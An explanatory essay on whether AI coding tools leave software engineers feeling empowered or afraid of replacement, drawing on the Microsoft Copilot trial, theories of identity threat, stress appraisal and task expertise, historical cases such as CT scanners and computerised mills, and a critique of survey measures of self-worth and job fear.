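# Whether AI coding tools make software engineers feel empowered or afraid of being replaced

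## The two hypotheses and the terms needed to compare them

AI coding tools are programs that write, explain or change software for engineers. They run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2021 they have gone from finishing the line an engineer is typing to carrying out whole programming tasks. Most professional programmers now use them.

Researchers have studied how much time AI coding tools save more closely than how engineers feel about themselves and their jobs after they start using the tools every day. The tools might make engineers feel more capable, free them from the dull parts of the job and make them more eager to start work. They might also make engineers wonder how long employers will keep paying for skills that took years to learn, when a program can do the same work in a minute.

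Researchers at Microsoft compared these two expectations in 2023. The company had offered its engineers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from its subsidiary GitHub, since the summer of 2022, but many had still not tried it. For a short period, the researchers could therefore watch people use such a tool for the first time. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) wondered whether engineers would feel "empowered and excited" or would "feel dejected and fear for their jobs" once they had seen what Copilot could do. These "conflicting hypotheses", as they called them, did not come from a theory. So little was known at the time that the researchers described their work as mainly inductive, meaning that they gathered evidence first and then looked for patterns in it.

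The *empowerment hypothesis* is that working with AI coding tools makes engineers feel more valuable and gives them more energy and enjoyment. The *replacement hypothesis* is that seeing what the tools can do makes engineers feel obsolete and insecure in their jobs.

### Identity, threat and insecurity

"Feeling obsolete" can mean several things, and a hypothetical example helps to separate them. Ruth, a software engineer, has maintained a company's payment system for twelve years. Colleagues bring her the bugs nobody else can find, and she thinks of herself as the person who finds them.

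That self-description is part of her *professional identity*. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) defines the term as the attributes, skills, functions, beliefs, values, motives and experiences by which people define themselves in a professional role. Two people with the same job title can have quite different professional identities. The engineer at the next desk may care mainly about building things that customers like, in which case he wouldn't mind a tool finding faults for him.

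*Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011) defines an *identity threat* as an experience that a person takes as a sign of possible harm to the value, meanings or enactment of an identity. Value is the esteem or worth that people place on the identity, according to George Mason University's *What happens when you can't be yourself at work* (2023). Ruth's identity loses value if her manager remarks that an AI tool could have found last week's fault. Its meanings shift if "engineer" at her company comes to mean someone who approves code instead of someone who understands it. Enactment is the chance to live the identity out, and Ruth loses some of that whenever a tool repairs a fault before she opens the report. Whether such an event is a threat depends largely on how the person takes it, and an engineer who had always regarded fault-finding as a chore would be glad of the tool's repair.

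When people's work no longer fits their identity, they often revise that identity, a process researchers call *identity work*. Ruth might come to see herself as the person who knows which of the tool's repairs to trust.

*Job insecurity* is the perceived risk of losing one's job or valued parts of it. Because it is a perception, an engineer can feel insecure at a company that is hiring, or secure at one that is about to cut their team. Research on technostress, the strain of using and adapting to technology, uses the narrower term *techno-insecurity*. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) includes fears of replacement, devaluation and falling behind under this term.

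Identity threat and job insecurity overlap when the part of the job Ruth values is also part of her identity. Otherwise, she can experience one without the other. She could be certain of her salary for ten years and miss the work she used to do, or enjoy every day with the new tool while expecting her team of eight to shrink to four.

### Predictions that could fail

Each hypothesis becomes testable once it names a rating that should move and the direction in which it should go.

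| What engineers rate | Empowerment hypothesis | Replacement hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Their own skill and value | Rises | Falls |
| Energy at work and enjoyment of it | Rise | Fall if engineers feel dejected; may hold steady if they only worry |
| "I cannot be replaced by AI" | No clear prediction | Agreement falls |
| Security in the job | No clear prediction | Falls |

Butler and colleagues put statements and ratings of this kind to engineers before and after a three-week randomised controlled trial, a study in which chance decides who gets the tool. Comparing engineers who have the tool with those who don't can show the predictions to be wrong. If energy rises equally in both groups, Copilot did not cause the rise, and the empowerment hypothesis gains no support. If agreement with "I cannot be replaced by AI" holds steady or rises among Copilot users, that counts against the replacement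 hypothesis, at least for that tool over three weeks. Agreement had room to fall, since 65% of the engineers agreed with the statement at the start, 10% thought AI could replace them, and most of the others were neutral.

Some results look like support for one of the hypotheses but are not. Ruth may like Copilot the way she likes a faster laptop, so liking it more doesn't show that she feels more valuable or has more energy. Similarly, an engineer can think AI could do the job without worrying about being replaced. In the first survey, 78% of the engineers who answered thought they could find a new job fairly easily, and someone in that position has less to fear from a tool that does the current one.

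The replacement hypothesis is also hard to test by handing out a tool, because it concerns the effect of seeing what the tools can do, and people can see that without using them. In the summer of 2023, the news was full of AI announcements and talk of whether the tools would replace programmers, and engineers in both groups could read it. A trial that finds no difference between the groups therefore leaves open the possibility that everyone was already somewhat afraid, though it does rule out a large increase in fear from a few weeks of use.

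If engineers' fear of being replaced comes from what the tools can do, it should grow as the tools become more capable. A single trial isn't enough to test that prediction, which requires evidence from several years.

### How both can hold

The hypotheses contradict each other on whether AI coding tools make engineers feel more or less valuable, and on whether the tools improve or worsen their mood. They are otherwise compatible, because an engineer can enjoy the work today and still worry that it will be gone in a few years.

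The simplest way both hypotheses could be true is if they describe different engineers. After three weeks with Copilot, one participant in the Microsoft trial was "more excited to code than ever before", while others feared that AI would soon replace them or that companies would need fewer engineers. This difference may be related to seniority. Melegati cites interviews with 11 engineers at one large company, in which juniors saw a threat to their ownership of the work, while seniors saw a threat to their control over the code and responsibility for it. Interviews with so few people at a single employer can't establish a pattern, but the possibility is worth investigating.

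Both hypotheses can also be true of the same engineer at different times. Most of the experienced AI users in GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* (2025) recalled that their view of the profession's future improved only after their own work changed, and that what once felt like an existential threat now felt like an advantage. The reverse is just as possible. Ruth might enjoy the tool for a year, then begin to worry when her company leaves two vacancies unfilled.

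Some engineers feel empowered and afraid of being replaced at the same time. One participant in the trial reported that Copilot made some of the work easier, but also that it showed "fewer devs will be needed in the near future". Alami and colleagues found the same mixture in 2026, when they interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began to adopt AI. Interviewees described strain and loss but also accepted the tools, and there was little sign that they opposed them. Alami and colleagues point out that someone may experience the same AI capability as a challenge that builds mastery, or as a threat to competence, control or employment.

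Large surveys can hint at this mixture but rarely establish it. Every year, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its readers and other people who write code. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 62% of those who answered one question had a favourable attitude to AI tools, and 33% of those who answered another were not happy at work. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so in principle the two groups might not overlap at all. Unhappiness at work is also much broader than fear of losing a job to AI.

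If a tool encourages half of a group and frightens the other half to the same degree, the average rating does not change, and the tool appears to have had no effect. A single survey question about feelings toward AI also makes an engineer who is delighted with the work but anxious about the job give one answer for two feelings. To separate the hypotheses, researchers need to ask about the work and the job separately and report the spread of answers as well as the average.

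### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

Early coding assistants suggested the next line or few lines as the engineer typed, and the engineer accepted the suggestion or kept typing. One participant in the Microsoft trial noted that Copilot "mostly just gives me line-by-line autocompletion". With the chat tools that came next, engineers described a problem in ordinary words, read the answer and copied whatever was useful. Some engineers in the trial already worked this way in 2023, often instead of searching the web. Code editors with built-in AI then made the copying unnecessary.

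An engineer using a coding agent describes a task, and the agent works out the steps, edits the files and returns a finished change for review. Few people outside specialist circles knew about agents in 2023. In 2025, developers used GitHub's agent to merge more than a million pull requests (proposed code changes) within five months of its release.

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of its survey respondents using AI tools of any kind rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Use of agents grew later and faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of people in a smaller poll of 1,100 in April 2026 used agents at work, compared with 31% in the 2025 survey, and that 37% used them daily, compared with 14%. The most recent figures, from more than 30,000 respondents, are in Stack Overflow's *The results of the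 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Among respondents who use AI, 66% work with coding agents, and among those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so every day.

These numbers come from volunteers and not a random sample of programmers, because Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, as Our World in Data notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The yearly question also changed in 2026, from tools in the "development process" to tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work". The rise in agent use is too steep for such changes to fully explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

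The typical user in 2026 directs one agent and checks its work. In the April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% did not let them make system changes without approval.

In 2023, GitHub's researchers found that programmers were eager for AI summaries and suggested plans but reluctant to let AI write the code for whole tasks. The programmers doubted that the tools were reliable enough, and they also saw writing code as central to who they were. One of them asked, "If I'm not writing the code, what am I doing?"

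Ruth's case shows how much the generation of the tool matters. The Copilot of early 2023 would have saved her some typing but left the fault-finding to her, so a survey that year might well have found her pleased and secure. By 2026 debugging, the work she is known for, is among the most common uses of AI in programming, at 61% in the Stack Overflow survey. Her honest answer in 2023 would tell a reader little about how she feels now. One participant in the trial allowed for this kind of change, and was sure that no AI coding tool could replace them, "at least not in their current state!"

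Engineers can become more optimistic as AI tools improve. Most of those GitHub interviewed in 2025 had begun as sceptics or timid users, and they grew more optimistic as they handed over more of their work. They saw the change as a reinvention of their craft. But GitHub sells these tools, and it chose 22 engineers who already used AI for more than half of their coding and worked with at least four AI products. This excluded anyone who had tried agents, disliked them and stopped, so the interviews can't show how common this growing optimism is.

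The people who use the tools have also changed. Copilot was optional for Microsoft's engineers when the trial began. At the Danish company that Alami and colleagues studied, management appointed "AI ambassadors" to speed up adoption and had staff assess their own use against an "AI maturity model". Engineers who try an assistant out of curiosity may feel quite differently about it than engineers whose employer expects them to use one, so a comparison of 2023 with 2026 has to account for this as well as for changes in the tools.

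## Why theory predicts both reactions

Butler and colleagues did not take their two hypotheses from a theory, but psychologists and economists had studied similar situations for decades. Their theories explain how the same tool can encourage one engineer and frighten another. Psychologists look at what people care about and what they think they can cope with, while economists look at which tasks a machine takes over and who can do the rest.

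### Challenge or threat

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued that stress comes from how people judge a situation, a process they called *appraisal*. People consider whether something they care about is at stake and whether they can cope. As Alami and colleagues summarize the theory, stress arises when people judge that the demands on them exceed their resources, such as skill, time, money and help from others. People experience the same demand as a *challenge* if they think they have the resources and see something to gain, or as a *threat* if they think they lack the resources.

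Suppose Ruth's company introduces a coding agent and wants everyone to use it by the end of the month. Ruth can check its work against twelve years of knowledge, and her manager gives her Fridays to practise, so she may well look forward to it. Her colleague Owen is just as good a programmer, but his contract runs out in the summer and his manager expects twice as much work from him straight away. Owen has less time and more to lose, so he is more likely to feel threatened by it. Because the theory concerns the resources people think they have, an excellent engineer who underrates their own skill can feel threatened too.

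Some researchers add another category, *hindrance*, for demands that get in the way of the work. Rynek, in a doctoral thesis on work stress, distinguishes threat from both challenge and hindrance. An engineer who spends an hour repairing an agent's broken code is probably annoyed with the tool, but complaining about it in a survey would not show that they fear for their job.

An employer can therefore change how engineers react without changing the tool, for example by giving them time to learn it or by promising not to cut jobs. A study that records only who has the tool will miss the employer's influence.

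### Autonomy and competence

Alami and colleagues point out that people can be free of stress and still lose their sense of agency or fulfilment at work. *Self-determination theory*, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, deals with that kind of loss. According to the theory, people are motivated and well when their circumstances satisfy three needs: autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being good at what they do) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people).

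An AI coding tool can raise or lower each of these. Engineers gain some control over their week when they decide for themselves which tasks to hand over, and lose some when their employer grades them on how much they use the tool. Control over the code matters as well. Alami and colleagues cite a large survey in which feeling that they were losing it was a primary reason developers declined AI assistants.

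Engineers' sense of competence depends on whether they can credit the result to themselves. An engineer who uses an assistant to write a program in an unfamiliar language may come away feeling more capable, but one who pastes in a working answer without understanding it has no reason to feel better at the job. Relatedness may suffer if colleagues who used to bring an engineer their hardest bugs start taking them to the agent instead.

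In the interviews that Melegati cites, juniors and seniors felt AI's effect on all three needs differently. AI can also help meet one of a person's needs while making another harder to meet. Handing over tedious work may give Ruth more freedom to plan her day but fewer conversations with her team.

Self-determination theory explains why engineers might enjoy their work more or less. It does little to predict whether they will keep their jobs, since someone can feel autonomous and competent and still be made redundant.

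### Protecting, revising or leaving an identity

Petriglieri defined identity threat and then proposed a theory of how people respond to it. They can protect the identity as it is or restructure it. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* (Holmes, Whitman and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways of doing each.

To protect her identity as the person who finds the faults, Ruth might criticise whatever threatens it, perhaps by collecting the agent's worst mistakes. She might play it down and stop mentioning the days she spends tracing faults by hand. Or she might argue for its worth by explaining to her manager why a payment system needs someone who understands it. To restructure the identity, she could change what it means to her, so that finding faults includes judging the agent's repairs. She could also care less about it, or give it up and leave programming.

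Petriglieri expected criticism and concealment to leave the threat in place, because neither changes the identity or how the other side sees it. That seems plausible for AI tools, since Ruth's list of mistakes won't affect what the agent can do next year.

Protective responses also make surveys harder to interpret. An engineer who strongly agrees with "I cannot be replaced by AI" may feel secure, or may be defending an identity that has just been threatened. Feeling secure would be evidence against the replacement hypothesis, while defensiveness is what the hypothesis predicts.

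Holmes and colleagues tested the theory by asking business students and working professionals to describe a time when they felt that one of their social identities was under threat. Only 28 of the 84 accounts they analysed in depth fitted Petriglieri's categories. In 25 of these, the person protected the identity, and in the other three they restructured it. Many of the remaining accounts described simpler responses. In 24, people took what the researchers called constructive action, in 14 they ignored the threat, and in five they asked for help. Constructive action ended the threat in 18 of the 24 cases, while the threat remained in 12 of the 14 cases where people ignored it.

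These were mostly conflicts between people, and the study covered identities such as race and gender, which are harder to revise than a professional one. Engineers may therefore restructure their identities more often than three times in 84. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Petriglieri's six responses cover everything engineers do when a tool takes over work they value.

More direct evidence supports the idea that a task's importance matters. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a systematic review of how practitioners adapt their work to generative AI, found that people felt threatened and devalued in their role when they handed over tasks they saw as central to their professional identity. Others redefined their role and saw the change as a chance to grow. Organisational change is especially likely to trigger identity threats, according to George Mason University.

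### Which tasks the machine takes

Fear of losing a job is partly a judgement about the labour market. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that when machines take over some of the tasks in a job, the effect on pay depends on which tasks they take. The usual, simpler expectation is that employers will need fewer people for the job and pay them less.

The two economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. A person can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it. Everyone in the job must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest of these determines who can get in. Once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more.

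If a machine takes over the easier tasks in a job, workers spend more time on the hard ones and produce more. Outsiders still lack the expertise to compete with them, so the workers' pay rises. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, less expert people can do the rest. They gain by entering the job, but the competition puts pressure on existing workers' pay. In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always increases total output but never benefits everyone.

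Their main example is two kinds of American clerk who both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work, such as price calculations, and kept counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, but their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

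The same pattern appears across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson used the words in each task's description to estimate how much expertise the task required, treating rare words specific to one field as a sign of expertise. They report in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank.

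Autor and Thompson expect AI to affect junior and senior software engineers in opposite ways. Standard code and routine debugging are inexpert tasks for senior engineers, so they can do more design when AI takes over that work. For many juniors, writing working code is the most expert thing they do and their main value to an employer. Autor and Thompson therefore expect pay to rise for seniors and fall for juniors, although they think the number of entry-level jobs could grow as people with less technical skill come in.

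### Owen's week, with invented numbers

Suppose Owen works 40 hours a week and finishes three features. He spends 16 hours on boilerplate (standard code that differs little from one program to the next), 16 on design and eight on code review. The expertise needed, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 2 for boilerplate, 5 for review and 8 for design. AI then takes over either all the boilerplate or all the design, and Owen uses the free hours to build more features. These numbers are invented.

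| | Before | AI takes the boilerplate | AI takes the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on boilerplate | 16 | 0 | 27 |
| Hours on design | 16 | 27 | 0 |
| Hours on review | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Average expertise of the work | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Expertise needed to hold the job | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| People in 100 who could do the job | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Features finished per week | 3 | 5 | 5 |

AI saves 16 hours on every three features in both cases, so Owen finishes five a week either way, and a study that measured only productivity would show no difference. If AI writes the boilerplate, his remaining work requires more expertise, and no additional people can compete for it. If AI does the design, the hardest task left is review. If expertise is spread evenly among 100 people, as Autor and Thompson assume, 50 of them can then do his job instead of 20, and he has to compete with them when his contract comes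 up for renewal.

Teaching slides from MIT (2026) show the same pattern for a job that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks are inexpert, pay rises and employment holds steady or falls. If they are expert, employment rises and pay holds steady or falls.

Owen could be paid more and still enjoy his job less. If he became an engineer because he likes solving design problems, he will be both happier and better paid without the boilerplate. But if he likes writing code, he will be paid more to spend 27 hours a week on design that he doesn't enjoy. The engineers GitHub interviewed in 2023, who saw writing code as central to who they were, might have felt the same way.

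Higher pay doesn't make every job safe either. Ruth's team of eight used to finish 24 features a week. If each engineer finishes five, five engineers are enough, unless the company wants more software. Autor and Thompson's model rules this problem out by assuming that demand grows strongly as production gets cheaper, though they acknowledge that saturated demand could also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. An engineer could correctly expect both a more valuable job and a smaller team.

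The example also assumes that nobody has to check the AI's work. Software that added up columns of figures needed little checking, but AI makes design mistakes that a less experienced reviewer may not notice. If only people who could have produced the design can judge it, review needs an expertise of 8 and the job stays closed to newcomers. Owen's pay would then be fairly safe while he spent 27 hours a week on boilerplate. Engineers' pay will probably depend more on how far employers can let less expert people approve AI's work than on how much of the work AI does.

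Autor and Thompson derived their main results for automation that starts with simple tasks and moves up to expert ones. AI may not follow that order, because it can learn skills from examples without anyone writing down the rules. They also describe how automation's effect can reverse within one occupation. Inventory systems first reduced the expertise needed for Amazon's warehouse jobs, and robots may now make the remaining jobs more technical, better paid and scarcer. Similarly, engineers who gain while AI automates their routine work could lose once it automates their design work.

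### What happened to radiologists

Earlier technologies also upset skilled workers' sense of themselves. Alami and colleagues cite the mechanisation of coal mining in the 1950s, when researchers recorded anxiety and a loss of meaning among miners. Two studies from the 1980s are closer to software engineering because they are about people who worked with information and kept their jobs while the work itself changed.

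The organisational researcher Stephen Barley watched two Massachusetts hospitals introduce CT scanners. He observed the radiologists, who are doctors, and the technologists, who operate the machines, before the scanners came and for almost nine months after they started running. Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell his study in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*.

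At the hospital Barley called Suburban, a radiologist with CT experience worked more and more closely with the technologists for three weeks. Then five radiologists without CT experience began to take turns in the scanning area. Technologists discreetly taught them, and the radiologists asked technologists about diseases in the scans. Barley wrote that the radiologists were "anxious that they might make a serious mistake" and became hostile. They withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions without them.

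The hospital Barley called Urban put experienced radiologists together with technologists who were new to CT. The radiologists gave orders, usually without explaining them, and often took over the controls. When the technologists kept asking what to do next, the radiologists concluded that they weren't trying to learn.

Barley thought the same machine had led to different ways of working in the two hospitals. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analysed Barley's data with other statistical methods and found that the two departments did not hand decisions to technologists at different rates. That weakens the comparison between the hospitals but does not affect Barley's account of the radiologists' anxiety.

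AI coding tools resemble the scanner in that status can depend on who knows the new tool. An engineer with twenty years of experience may have to ask a recent graduate how to get good results from an agent, and feel much as Suburban's radiologists did. But the scanner produced images and the radiologists still made the diagnoses, so expertise shifted between two groups of people. A coding agent also does some of the work that corresponds to diagnosis. The radiologists feared looking incompetent, but nothing in Barley's account suggests they feared the scanner would replace them.

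According to Burri's *Doing distinctions*, magnetic resonance imaging later forced radiologists to renegotiate their visual expertise and rebuild their professional identity.

### What happened to mill workers and clerks

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff interviewed people whose work had moved onto computers at three paper mills, a drug maker, and firms in banking, insurance and telecommunications. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, describes pulp mill operators who had learned over years to judge the pulp directly. Watching a screen instead was cleaner and safer, but the skills they had built up suddenly seemed superfluous. One worker compared it to "driving down the highway with your lights out". Some didn't trust the computer, while others relied on it so completely that they could miss a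 problem on the mill floor that didn't show on the screen.

Many office workers found their jobs more mechanical and felt tied to their desks. But computers made other jobs in both offices and mills more interesting, and some people came to understand their company's work better. Zuboff explained the difference by whether computers were used to automate tasks or to "informate", which means turning what happens in a company into information that its workers can use. She thought the second use might be more valuable but that managers tended to restrict it to protect their own authority.

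Zuboff's findings also raise a problem for the economic argument. According to *Externalizing Knowledge*, an essay that discusses her book, workers complained that their jobs had become a constant challenge without a matching rise in pay. More demanding work may raise pay across an occupation over forty years, as Autor and Thompson found, but that does little to reassure a worker whose employer has just made the job harder.

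Software engineers who direct agents are in some ways like the mill operators. They have gone from making something to supervising a machine that makes it, and they risk losing the skills they need to notice its mistakes. But Zuboff described the operators as moving from "action-centered" work, based on physical cues, to "intellective" work, which the Los Angeles Times (1988) summarised as turning raw computer data into useful knowledge. Engineers already did intellective work, and AI takes over parts of it. However, they can read and test the code an agent writes, which gives them more control than an operator had over a system that others had programmed.

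### What counts as the core of the job

Each of these theories can explain either reaction after the fact. If an engineer is happy with a coding agent, researchers can conclude that she had the resources to cope or that it took over only her inexpert tasks, and if she is unhappy, that she lacked those resources or that it took over her expert tasks. The theories can predict her reaction only if researchers find out beforehand which tasks engineers regard as the core of their work.

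Economists and engineers may value the checking of AI-written code differently. Autor and Thompson's reasoning suggests that checking could be the most expert part of the job that remains, but many developers have never thought much of it. Melegati cites one survey in which developers found software testing mundane, and another of 220 software professionals in India, Canada, Cuba and China, in which the drawbacks of a testing career included tedium and being seen as "a second-class citizen". If AI writes the code and developers mostly test it, their work could keep its market value but lose much of its appeal. Testers might feel differently, since other developers' work would become more like theirs.

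Engineers' reactions also depend on whether the tools can do those core tasks. An engineer who takes pride in design had little to fear from Copilot in 2023 but may have more to fear from an agent that plans a whole change.

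## How surveys measure self-worth, energy and fear of replacement

Few surveys ask engineers which tasks they consider the core of their work. Most ask only about feelings, and a question's wording determines which of their feelings about AI engineers report.

Most of the questions are *Likert items*, statements that people rate, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). When several items are about the same feeling, researchers average the answers and call the set of items a *scale*.

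### What validating a scale means

To *validate* a scale, researchers collect evidence that it measures what its name suggests. They check that people understand the items as intended and that the scale is reliable, meaning that people who score high on one item tend to score high on related ones, and that a person's answers stay similar while the feeling stays the same. They also check that scores are related to other things as expected. For example, scores on a job insecurity scale should be higher at a company that has just announced layoffs. To compare countries or occupations, researchers need evidence that the scale works the same way in each.

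*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) presents a short scale intended to measure how threatened people feel by AI across very different uses of the technology. Its developers randomly assigned members of a German online panel to questions about AI in lending, hiring or medicine and compared the answers.

A scale can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) used the AI Anxiety Scale, which includes items on job replacement. The 109 respondents answered those items very consistently, with a reliability of 0.87 out of a possible 1. But one item reads "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may replace humans", and an engineer could agree with it while thinking of other people's jobs, such as translators', rather than their own.

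### The Microsoft trial's items

Butler and colleagues wrote their own survey statements for the Microsoft trial and did not validate them as a scale. Two concern engineers' sense of their own worth. "I am a highly trained individual" is mostly about past training, so three weeks with Copilot should hardly change how engineers rate it. "I possess a unique set of technical skills" compares the engineer with other people, so an engineer's rating could fall because her colleagues have started finding faults as quickly as she does, even if she is as good at it as ever.

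The survey item "I cannot be replaced by AI" measures what engineers think AI can do, not how they feel about it. It also doesn't specify a date, so one engineer may answer about today's tools and another about the next ten years.

Participants also rated their energy at work, their average productivity and how fulfilled they felt. A daily diary repeated the energy and productivity ratings, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). A single energy rating depends on sleep and meetings as much as on tools, but averaging three weeks of ratings evens out much of that variation. These ratings have the advantage of not mentioning AI, so engineers don't have to work out whether Copilot was the reason for a good day. Comparing the ratings with the control group's shows whether it made a difference.

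The lack of validation matters less for that comparison than for the percentages. If engineers misread a statement, both groups probably misread it in the same way, so a difference between them is still meaningful, though it is harder to say exactly what differs.

### AI skill threat

Cat Hicks, who founded the research group Developer Success Lab, introduced the idea of *AI skill threat* with colleagues in 2023. *The New Developer*, their study of more than 3,000 developers, defines it as fear, anxiety and worry that one's current skills will quickly become obsolete in the move to AI-assisted coding.

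Computer Weekly's *Fixing developer AI fear is a team effort* quotes from the survey questions behind the study's two best-known figures. When asked about "how generative AI will change software development", 45% of engineers reported at least some anxiety or unease. When asked whether many of their current skills would "become obsolete very quickly", 43% reported at least some worry.

The second item fits the definition closely. The first is much broader, since an engineer might be uneasy about more bugs or duller work. Yet *AI in Software Development* (2024), from Pluralsight, the training company that published the study, describes the 45% as developers who feared they could not succeed with their current skills. Both figures also include people who were only "somewhat" worried, so neither shows how many were seriously afraid.

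*Building For The New Developer* (Hicks, 2024) lists thoughts that are part of AI skill threat: engineers may think that others won't see them fairly, that they won't change their skills fast enough, or that they will lose what they love in their work. An engineer who expects to lose what they love may be experiencing identity threat even while their skills remain in demand.

Hicks describes the measures as new but built on validated scales. The team also planned to pre-register its hypotheses and analysis, recording them before analysing the data so that it couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. Pluralsight's *AI Toolkit Assessment*, a short version for software teams, calls its items "empirically validated", explaining that many people have answered them and that they are designed to be stable and reliable. That is mainly a claim about reliability. The study provides better evidence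 that the items measure a threat, because engineers who saw programming as a contest of innate brilliance scored higher, as its framework predicted. Neither kind of evidence shows whether engineers with high scores go on to lose their jobs or change careers.

### The five technostress creators

Technostress researchers divide its causes into five *technostress creators*. In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) reworded the survey items for each creator to refer to AI in software development. The invented examples in this table are about Owen, whose contract ends in the summer.

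| Technostress creator | What the AI version covers | Owen's example |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-overload | More work at a faster pace | His manager expects twice as much from him |
| Techno-invasion | Technology intruding on personal time | He tries out a new agent on Sunday |
| Techno-complexity | Difficulty learning and using AI | He can't tell why the agent keeps failing |
| Techno-insecurity | Worry about employment and professional relevance | He doubts that his contract will be renewed |
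| Techno-uncertainty | Constant changes in the technology | The company switches tools just as he has learned one |

The questionnaire has separate sections on topics such as career insecurity, confidence in one's professional ability, dependence on AI and emotional exhaustion. Because it measures these separately from the five creators, researchers can distinguish engineers who are overworked from those who expect to lose their jobs.

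The questionnaire rewords items from an established scale. Rewording an item can change what it measures, so evidence for the original version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Three software professionals tried out the questionnaire, which is enough to catch confusing sentences but far too few to validate it. De Souza Santos and colleagues have so far analysed only 121 people's answers to three open questions and are still collecting data for the statistical analysis.

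All five creators measure strain. If Owen rates them all 1, he isn't stressed by AI, but he may be delighted with it or indifferent to it. High scores on techno-insecurity would support the replacement hypothesis, but the empowerment hypothesis would gain little support from low scores on all five.

### Stack Overflow's question and DORA's scales

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked, "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" People could answer yes, no or "I'm not sure". The question specifies the current job, and people who can't tell don't have to guess. But a "yes" could mean anything from mild concern to dread, and "threat" could mean losing the job or seeing it get worse. The measure also has no published validation, and because it is a single question, there are no related items to check the answers against.

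The same survey measured job satisfaction with the options "Not Happy at Work", "Complacent at Work" and "Happy at Work". Someone who finds their job reasonably good has no obvious choice, since "complacent" suggests they have stopped trying.

DORA, Google's research programme on how teams build and deliver software, uses longer sets of questions. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists the ones used for its 2025 report. Four cover burnout over the past three months, including "Felt indifferent or cynical towards your work" and "Felt ineffective in your work". Seven measure what psychologists call *authentic pride* by asking how strongly people generally feel things like "Accomplished", "Confident" or "Like I have self-worth". Others ask about finding work meaningful, feeling that "the code I write is MY code", and the percentage of working time that felt valuable and worthwhile.

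The pride items match a scale that the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins validated in 2007, and the items on meaning match parts of the established Work and Meaning Inventory. They are therefore the best-tested measures of self-worth and meaning among the instruments described here. But people answer the pride items about how they feel "on the average", so the answers may change slowly after a new tool arrives. Psychologists also validated these scales as measures of feelings in general, not of AI's effect on them. DORA asks about AI use separately and has to look for a connection between the two sets of answers.

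The questions behind DORA's 2025 report don't cover losing a job to AI. DORA would record that an engineer felt proud and rested, but not that they were convinced the company would dismiss them next year. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists a shorter set for sorting teams into profiles, which covers burnout and valuable work but not pride, meaning or job loss to AI.

### Skills, job, occupation and newcomers

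People who say that AI is a threat may be thinking of their own skills, their current job, their occupation or the people about to enter it. The same person could give a different answer about each.

| Target | A question about it | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| My skills | Will the skills I use now become obsolete very quickly? | Yes, agents are learning to find faults |
| My current job | Is AI a threat to my current job? | No, the payment system still needs me |
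| My occupation | Will companies need fewer software engineers? | Yes, teams will be smaller |
| People entering it | Would I recommend this career to a friend starting out today? | No, there will be too few junior jobs |

Ruth would count as unworried in a survey that asked only about her current job, but as a pessimist in one that asked only about newcomers. *At What Cost?* (2026), a study of developers' well-being, cites an earlier survey of 99 programmers with a similar split. Most saw no immediate threat to their job security, but about half were concerned about future effects, particularly on entry-level work.

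In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked technology workers, including designers and managers as well as engineers, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend a career in their role to a friend starting out. They report that 53% would steer a newcomer away. However, questions of this type usually count every rating from 0 to 6 as negative. If Segal and Rachitsky did the same, the 53% includes people who gave a lukewarm 6 and wouldn't discourage a newcomer.

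Even fears about one's own work can have several parts. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) separately measured threats to the nature of people's work, their control over it, their expertise and their status among about 2,050 employees. Threat to status varied slightly with people's level in the company, but threat to the nature of their work did not vary detectably, a difference that averaging all four would have hidden.

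### Losing the job or doing more in it

A software engineer might worry that AI will replace her, or that she will keep her job but have to do twice as much work for the same pay. Her employer could ease the first worry by promising not to cut staff, but that promise wouldn't limit her workload.

Segal and Rachitsky gave people a list of worries about AI's effect on their careers. 22% chose "losing my job to AI", while 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay. A question on whether AI "threatens" people's jobs might not have separated these worries, because both groups could have answered "yes".

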